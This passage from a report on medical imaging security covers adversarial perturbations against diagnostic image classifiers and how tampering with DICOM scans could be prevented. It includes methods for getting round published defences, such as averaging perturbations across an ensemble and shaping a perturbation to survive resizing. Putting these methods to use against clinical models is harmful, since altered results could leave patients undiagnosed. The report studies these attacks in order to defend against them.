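The same experiments show how much an attacker gains from full knowledge of the model. Finlayson and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, which were 88% to 95% accurate on unaltered images. Perturbations computed from each classifier's own weights reduced its accuracy to zero. When the team computed them on a separately trained surrogate model instead, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye photos, 15.1% for chest X-rays and 37.9% for skin photos.

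However, the surrogates were unusually similar to the targets. They had the same architecture (arrangement of layers), and both had started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. According to Bortsova and colleagues, every earlier study of this kind in medical imaging had also trained the surrogate on the same images as the target. A real attacker would often have to guess the architecture and use different images.

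To measure how much this matters, Bortsova and colleagues tested surrogates that resembled the target to different degrees, changing each pixel by at most 1% of the full brightness range. The table shows the target's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and a lower figure means a more successful attack. None of these networks was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Surrogate | Retinal photos | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
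|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as many other images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The attack was weak when the attacker knew little about the target model. It still reduced the models' average performance, which might be enough for a saboteur. An attacker who wanted a wrong answer about one particular patient could not rely on it, and without access to the target model could not test beforehand whether it would work.

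Attacks on retinal photos and chest X-rays were much more effective when both networks had started from ImageNet weights. When the networks also shared an architecture and training images, the AUC for retinal photos fell from 0.94 to 0.00, which means the model ranked practically every sick eye below every healthy one. Even with a different architecture, it fell to 0.24. For chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.31 with the same architecture and to 0.50 with a different one. Developers often use ImageNet weights because they save time and can improve accuracy, so a model built from standard parts may be much easier to attack than the table suggests. The effect was reversed for lymph-node slides, and Bortsova and colleagues think this is because ImageNet weights hadn't improved the model's accuracy on them.

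The researchers chose the 1% limit because it was the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. Three of them judged this by comparing images side by side, and at that limit they could faintly see the perturbation on chest X-rays. The researchers recommend a blind test with medical experts but did not run one. A radiologist without the original for comparison might notice less than the three researchers did.

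Much of the research assumes the attacker knows more than this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies and found that only five tested an attacker without full access to the model. Each of the 16 used a single dataset. When Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets, the results varied considerably, and some models were resistant. A success rate of nearly 100% in one study is therefore a poor guide to how another hospital's model would behave.

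An attacker who buys the product and extracts the model, as Levy and colleagues suggest, would avoid most of this uncertainty and could probably also get past defences added to the model. Levy and colleagues tested five published defences for medical models and evaded them all. One was a detector that flagged unusual internal activity in the network. They defeated it with a perturbation that misled the network while keeping its activity close to normal. Another defence averaged the outputs of several networks. They misled the whole group by computing a perturbation for each network and adding the average of these perturbations to the image.

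### Surviving the steps before the model

Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the attacker could alter the exact input the network receives. In a hospital, the attacker would more often alter the stored scan, which software converts before the model analyses it.

CT scans show how this conversion affects a small change. A CT file records density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. The range is too wide for 256 shades of grey, so software often selects a "window" of densities and spreads the shades across it. Everything below the window becomes black and everything above it white. For a window that starts at $L$ and is $W$ units wide, a density of $H$ gets the grey level

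$$g = \mathrm{round}\!\left(255 \times \frac{H - L}{W}\right), \quad \text{limited to } 0 \le g \le 255.$$

In a lung window from −1,350 to 150 HU, one grey level covers about 5.9 HU. In a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 HU, it covers about 1.6 HU. If an attacker adds 2 HU to four pixels, the change is smaller than one grey level in the lung window but larger than one in the soft-tissue window.

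| Pixel before the change | Grey level in the lung window | Grey level in the soft-tissue window |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, −850 HU | 85, stays 85 | 0, stays 0 |
| Lung, −848 HU | 85, becomes 86 | 0, stays 0 |
| Liver, 60 HU | 240, stays 240 | 140, becomes 142 |
| Bone, 700 HU | 255, stays 255 | 255, stays 255 |

Limiting the range, or clipping, can destroy a perturbation completely. In the soft-tissue window, nearly all of the lung is black before and after the attack, so a small change there would never reach a model that used this window. An attacker who didn't know which window the software applied could lose most of the perturbation.

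Rounding provides much less protection than a reader might infer from the table. In the lung window, a 2 HU change is about a third of a grey level, so rounding leaves roughly two-thirds of the pixels unchanged and moves the rest by a whole level, about three times as far as the attacker intended. Averaged over many pixels, the change is therefore close to the intended one.

In the earlier example of a model that computes a weighted sum, the score rose by 26 when every pixel moved one level in the attacker's chosen direction. With the 2 HU change, 34% of the pixels move and the score rises by about 8.9, the same as it would without rounding.

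Rounding erases perturbations too small for the image file to store. CT files typically store whole numbers of HU, so if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.4 HU, every pixel rounds back to its original value. In the laboratory, researchers can give a network fractions of a grey level that an ordinary image file can't hold.

The scanner's own noise would help hide the perturbation from a person. In a typical body CT, the noise has a standard deviation of around 10 HU or more, and it is often higher in low-dose lung scans. A limit of 1% of the range, like the one Bortsova and colleagues used, would allow changes of 4 HU in the soft-tissue window, which is well within the noise, and 15 HU in the lung window, which is comparable to it. The noise wouldn't necessarily protect the model, because it is already in the scan when the attacker computes the perturbation. It would be more of an obstacle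 to a pattern prepared in advance for scans the attacker had never seen.

Resizing can weaken a perturbation more. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 pixels across to 256, making each new pixel the average of 64 old ones. If the perturbation brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels more or less at random, the changes mostly cancel, and a change of 2.5 grey levels shrinks to about 0.3. But if the attacker knows about the resizing and brightens or darkens all 64 pixels together, the full 2.5-level change remains. An attacker who has the product's conversion software can also account for clipping and rounding, while one who has to guess may lose most of the effect.

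Compression is probably less likely to disrupt a perturbation in a hospital scan, which is usually uncompressed, than in a phone photo uploaded by a patient. Lossless compression would preserve every pixel exactly, but the lossy compression most phones use discards fine detail and could remove part of the perturbation.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) found in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* that random noise could undo the effect of a perturbation. They trained three kinds of network on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photos, and attacked them with four standard methods. They then added noise with a standard deviation of about 3% of the brightness range and reran the networks. The output hardly changed on clean images, but on attacked images it usually returned to what it had been before the attack.

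They turned this into a detector that raises an alarm when the noise changes the answer by more than it normally does on clean images. On average, it caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. If it checked one image per study on a system as busy as the one Chatterjee and colleagues built, it would raise a false alarm about every two days.

This result conflicts with Finlayson and colleagues, who describe adversarial examples as robust to random noise. It also doesn't follow from the weighted-sum model, in which noise of this strength would typically shift the score by only 0.4 and leave the attacker's gain of 26 almost intact. Real networks must therefore respond less simply than a weighted sum, at least to standard perturbations. The detector might not stop an attacker who knew about it, because they could look for a perturbation that still worked after the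 noise, much as Levy and colleagues did with other defences.

### A decision that nobody corrects

A perturbation changes only the model's answer, so the harm depends on how that answer is used. The clearest example of an autonomous reader is the software the FDA allowed to be sold in April 2018, which checks retinal photos for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. If a perturbation made the software miss the disease, the patient might go untreated until the next examination, and no specialist would have looked at the photo. The patient would gain nothing from this, so the attacker would have to be someone else with access to the camera or the connection.

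Triage software, which moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, is a weaker target. A perturbation could make the software miss a brain haemorrhage, so the scan would not be moved up. The radiologist would still see the haemorrhage, though perhaps too late. Levy and colleagues mention the opposite motive, a patient who wants to be treated sooner. That patient's scan might be read earlier, but the advantage would end when the radiologist opened the scan.

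When a radiologist reads every image and the model only assists, a perturbation that hides a disease leaves the patient relying on the radiologist's unaided judgement. Radiologists also miss things. Ghamizi and colleagues cite an older finding that the error rate on abnormal chest X-rays was 32% when experts looked back at them. If the hospital bought the model to catch such errors, some patients would lose that protection. A perturbation that makes the model report a disease that isn't there would do less harm, as long as the radiologist checked the image and dismissed the finding.

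Finlayson and colleagues argue that a human check may not help with borderline images, because even specialists disagree about them. An auditor who isn't sure whether a mole is malignant has no firm reason to overrule the software. This is probably their best answer to the sceptics. It applies more to insurance checks and clinical trials, where an attacker can gain from many small changes, than to an attempt to hide one patient's obvious tumour. But a perturbation is also less necessary for borderline images, since a dermatologist could get a different score by taking another photo of the mole.

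At least one test, the camera sticker described earlier, used a calculated perturbation against real skin-cancer apps. The evidence for hospital models is less direct. Finlayson, Bortsova and Levy and their colleagues all attacked networks they had trained themselves, mostly on public images. A commercial product may use private training data and convert scans in unpublished ways, both of which would make an outsider's attack harder. But it may also be built on a standard network with ImageNet weights, which would make the attack easier.

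## What encryption and digital signatures would stop

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since. It would show tampering whether an attacker added a perturbation or a tumour. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. DICOM has supported both for about 25 years, but few hospitals seem to use either on their internal networks.

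### How a scanner would sign an image

Signing requires a pair of keys. The scanner keeps the private key secret, while anyone may have the public key. A certificate, which is a small file issued by an authority that the hospital trusts, links the public key to the scanner. DICOM (2025) describes the signing procedure in a proposal to update the standard's terminology. Together with the check at the other end, it would work like this:

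1. The scanner's software selects the parts of the file to sign, including the pixel data, and puts them in a fixed order.
2. It runs them through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of bits called a digest. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits.
3. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest.
4. It stores the signature, the certificate and a list of the signed parts in the file's header. It can also add a timestamp from an outside service as proof of when the signature existed.
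5. The viewer or the model's server recomputes the digest from the file it receives. It then uses the public key to check that the signature matches this digest, and checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate.

If $m$ is the signed data, $m'$ the data that arrive and $H$ the hash function, the two ends compute

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}\big(H(m)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{\text{public}}\big(s, H(m')\big),$$

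and the check succeeds only if $H(m') = H(m)$.

If an attacker brightens one pixel by one grey level, about half of the 256 bits in the digest change, just as they would if the attacker had added a tumour. The chance that the new digest matches the old one by accident is about 1 in $10^{77}$. A hospital therefore doesn't have to decide which kind of tampering is likelier before it starts signing images, and it doesn't need examples of forgeries, as a detector trained on edited scans does. A perturbation too small for the file to store would leave the signature valid, but it wouldn't reach the model either.

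A digital signature check shows only whether a scan has changed since it was signed. To find out which pixels changed and whether the change matters, someone would need to compare the scan with an untouched copy.

A digital signature protects only the parts of a file that are signed. For signatures made by the device that creates an image, DICOM (2024) requires these to include at least the pixel data, equipment details, and the identifiers of the file and the examination, but not the patient's name. Staff can therefore correct a misspelled name without breaking the signature, but someone could also put one patient's name on another patient's scan. A manufacturer can prevent this by having the device sign the name too.

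Deleting images is another way around a signature. A CT scanner often stores each slice as a separate file, so if someone deletes a slice, the signatures on the others remain valid. DICOM partly addresses this with a separate document that lists the files in an examination and can include a signature or digest for each one. Software that checked this list would detect a missing or replaced slice.

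### How encrypted transfer differs

Encrypted transfer protects an image only while it travels between two machines. With TLS, the machines agree on temporary keys, and the sender encrypts the data and attaches check values that reveal any change on the way. Once the image arrives, the archive may store it as an ordinary file. A digital signature stays with the file but does not hide the image.

Encryption may also cover only part of a file. Eichelberg and colleagues describe an early project for sending scans between hospitals. The computers were too slow to encrypt everything without delaying the transfer, so the project encrypted only the identifying details in the header. DICOM later standardised this method, which protects the patient's privacy but would still let an intruder change every pixel.

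DICOM has a format for discs that encrypts the whole file. A patient who knew the password could decrypt the scan, edit it and encrypt it again, and only a signature would reveal the edit. Software must also decrypt these files before sending them over a DICOM network.

### What each measure would catch along the route

The table assumes that the scanner signs its images and that the viewer or model refuses images that fail the check.

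| Change | Encrypted transfer | Scanner's signature |
|---|---|---|
| A device on the cable alters a scan | Prevents it, if the machines check each other's certificates | Reveals it |
| An intruder alters a file in the archive | No effect | Reveals it |
| Someone alters a scan on a disc | No effect | Reveals it |
| Malware alters the picture in the viewer | No effect | Misses it, if the change comes after the check |
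| Someone changes the scanner's settings | No effect | Misses it, because the scanner signs the altered image |
| A patient edits a photo before uploading it | No effect | Does not apply, because no scanner took the photo |

Properly configured TLS would have stopped the hidden device in the Israeli hospital from reading or altering scans. With digital signatures, the device could still have altered a scan, but the next program to check the signature would have detected the change. Neither measure would stop such a device from blocking a scan.

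An intruder in the archive can change a file but can't produce the scanner's signature for the new version. The easiest way around this is to delete the signature. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that this could work wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use, since the altered scan would look like one from an older machine. A hospital could respond by listing the scanners that sign and refusing unsigned images from them. DCMTK, a free toolkit that many DICOM products build on, can already do part of this job by checking signatures against a trusted authority and reporting a failure when a file has none.

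### Changes before signing and after checking

A signature shows only that an image hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. If someone changes an ultrasound scanner's thresholds or perturbs the raw data of a CT scan, the scanner will sign the misleading image as usual. Malware that controls the scanner's workstation could edit the image before it is signed, or might use the private key to sign a forgery. The valid signature might make the forgery harder to dispute.

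Older scanners that can't sign images leave more of the path to the archive unprotected. Eichelberg and colleagues cite a proposal to put a very small computer between the scanner and the archive to sign each image before passing it on. This is almost the same arrangement as the hidden device in the Israeli hospital, but used for the opposite purpose. An attacker who got between the scanner and the signing computer could still alter images unnoticed, so the hospital would have to physically protect the cable between them.

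A phone could sign each photo a patient takes as the camera captures it. The signature would expose later edits, such as a widened waist, but not ink beside a mole or a sticker on the lens, because those affect the image before it is signed.

NEMA describes an additional signature that the technician or physician who approves an image can request to show that the pixels are the ones they saw. The approver might notice a crude content edit made before signing, but would almost certainly approve an image with an invisible perturbation.

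Malware on a radiologist's workstation or a model's server could also alter the working copy of a scan after the software has verified its signature. The stored scan would still have a valid signature, so investigators could at least establish what the model should have received.

The archive can create a further gap by replacing signatures. Under one of the standard's optional sets of rules, a system that forwards images checks their signatures "wherever possible", removes any that permitted format changes may have broken, and adds its own, according to NEMA. A viewer can then confirm only that the image hasn't changed since the archive signed it, so an intruder who controlled the archive could alter the scan beforehand. A stricter set of rules requires the archive to pass on every value bit for bit, including the original signatures.

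### How little hospitals use them

The company that supplied the Israeli hospital's archive software had more than 2,000 installations worldwide. It told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not encrypt their imaging networks because this was "not common practice", and that some archive systems did not support encryption at all. Some suppliers offered digital signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital's imaging system use them.

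That was in 2019, but the default settings of newer products suggest that little has changed. The six products tested for *Is That Really My X-Ray?* in 2026 accepted DICOM connections without a login, as described earlier, and left images unencrypted by default in storage and in transit. Two also had administration panels protected only by a default password. Six products are a small sample, and a hospital may change the settings after installation.

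Internet scans provide a larger but less representative sample. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* reports that 94.4% of the exposed healthcare systems it found, including some that use other medical protocols, did not support encrypted transfer. Carefully run hospitals are less likely to be in that sample, so the share of systems without encryption inside hospitals could be lower.

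No comparable figure exists for signatures, but Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that very few scanners could sign images. A hospital can check whether a product supports signatures before buying it, because manufacturers publish a document describing how each product follows the DICOM standard. The template for that document (DICOM, 2026) has a section for supported signature types, which manufacturers mark "N/A" if there are none.

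### Why they remain rare

Hospitals leave some connections unencrypted partly because they keep old scanners, portals and databases that can't encrypt, and a new archive still has to communicate with them. Some hospitals also assume that a network without a direct internet connection doesn't need encryption. A gateway can add TLS to an old scanner's connection without changing the scanner, and researchers described one as early as 1999. Signatures are harder to add because both the device that creates the image and the software that opens it must support them. Eichelberg and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since hospitals have little reason to ask for a feature that their other machines lack, so manufacturers have little reason to build it.

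Certificates need ongoing maintenance. Every machine needs its own certificate and private key, along with rules about which other certificates to trust, and someone must renew each certificate before it expires. A department with 50 machines and one-year certificates would have to renew one almost every week. A missed renewal might stop a scanner from sending its images, which would worry most hospitals more than a kind of tampering nobody has confirmed. In 2020, no widely accepted standard for automatic renewal suited imaging networks. The team that tested the six products suggests that manufacturers leave encryption off because it requires a valid certificate.

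Ordinary processing, such as trimming spaces from a text field or writing a number in another format, can break a signature without changing the image. Compressed images are stored in fragments, and according to the DICOM standard, a signature can become invalid if software divides those fragments differently. Frequent false alarms would be as much of a problem for signatures as for software that looks for edits.

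Signatures also become less trustworthy, typically within a few years, as certificates expire and computers get better at breaking old methods. This matters because radiologists can detect a forgery in a new scan by comparing it with an older one, but only if they can trust the older scan. Eichelberg and colleagues consider it impractical to re-sign a large archive every few years. A certified timestamp can show that a signature existed while it was still trustworthy, but the timestamp eventually expires too. Publishing the digests in a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would remove the need for a trusted timestamping company.

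The DICOM rules are also outdated, because they still permit the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same digest. Making a forged scan match the digest of an existing scan is much harder, and nobody has shown a practical way to do it, so these functions are probably not the easiest target.

The certificates are a more immediate problem. Most certificate authorities and software libraries no longer support the certificate format that DICOM specifies, according to *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a draft from DICOM's security working group. The draft, which had its formal first reading in March 2026, proposes retiring both hash functions and adding eight new sets of signature rules. Under its preferred plan, a product could follow the new rules without being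 able to check old signatures, though manufacturers could add that ability.

### Watermarks

A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image's pixels. A "fragile" watermark breaks when someone alters the image, and may show where they changed it. It is also harder to remove than a signature in the header.

But a watermark changes the image, which is rarely acceptable in medicine. Many proposals therefore put it only in the background, but software can't always identify the background. A watermark might also affect diagnostic models. If only some training images had one, a network could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease, much as skin-cancer networks learned to respond to surgeons' ink. Eichelberg and colleagues add that nobody has standardised watermarks for medical images, and that the sender and receiver usually have to share a secret key. Mirsky and colleagues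 found no medical product that used them.

### What regulators ask for

In the US, the main document for device makers is FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February. It replaced a June 2025 version, partly to match the agency's new quality-management rules, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Its recommendations are not binding, but Section 524B of US device law imposes cybersecurity duties on makers of many connected devices.

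The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the security goals that these manufacturers must address, including authenticity and integrity. An imaging device that accepted altered scans without checking them would fit poorly with those goals. However, the list applies to medical devices in general and doesn't single out images or prescribe DICOM signatures.

The FDA names adversarial inputs as a threat in a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, from January 2025. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a company that advises device makers, its examples of AI risks that cyberattacks can affect include evasion, the usual term for misleading a model with altered inputs. The document, which advises makers of diagnostic models, is marked as a draft and not for implementation, and Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in October 2026.

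Other rules apply to hospitals as well as manufacturers. Yaben and colleagues argue that the open servers they found violate both HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and Article 32 of GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. They read Article 32 as requiring encryption, but this is slightly too strong, because the article lists encryption among the measures to use where appropriate. The article also mentions integrity, but not medical images or signatures. Yaben and colleagues add that the CE mark, the EU's safety marking for medical devices, requires cybersecurity controls, including encryption and authentication.

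Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must be able to resist, but the Act's requirements for AI in medical devices had not taken effect by the end of 2026.
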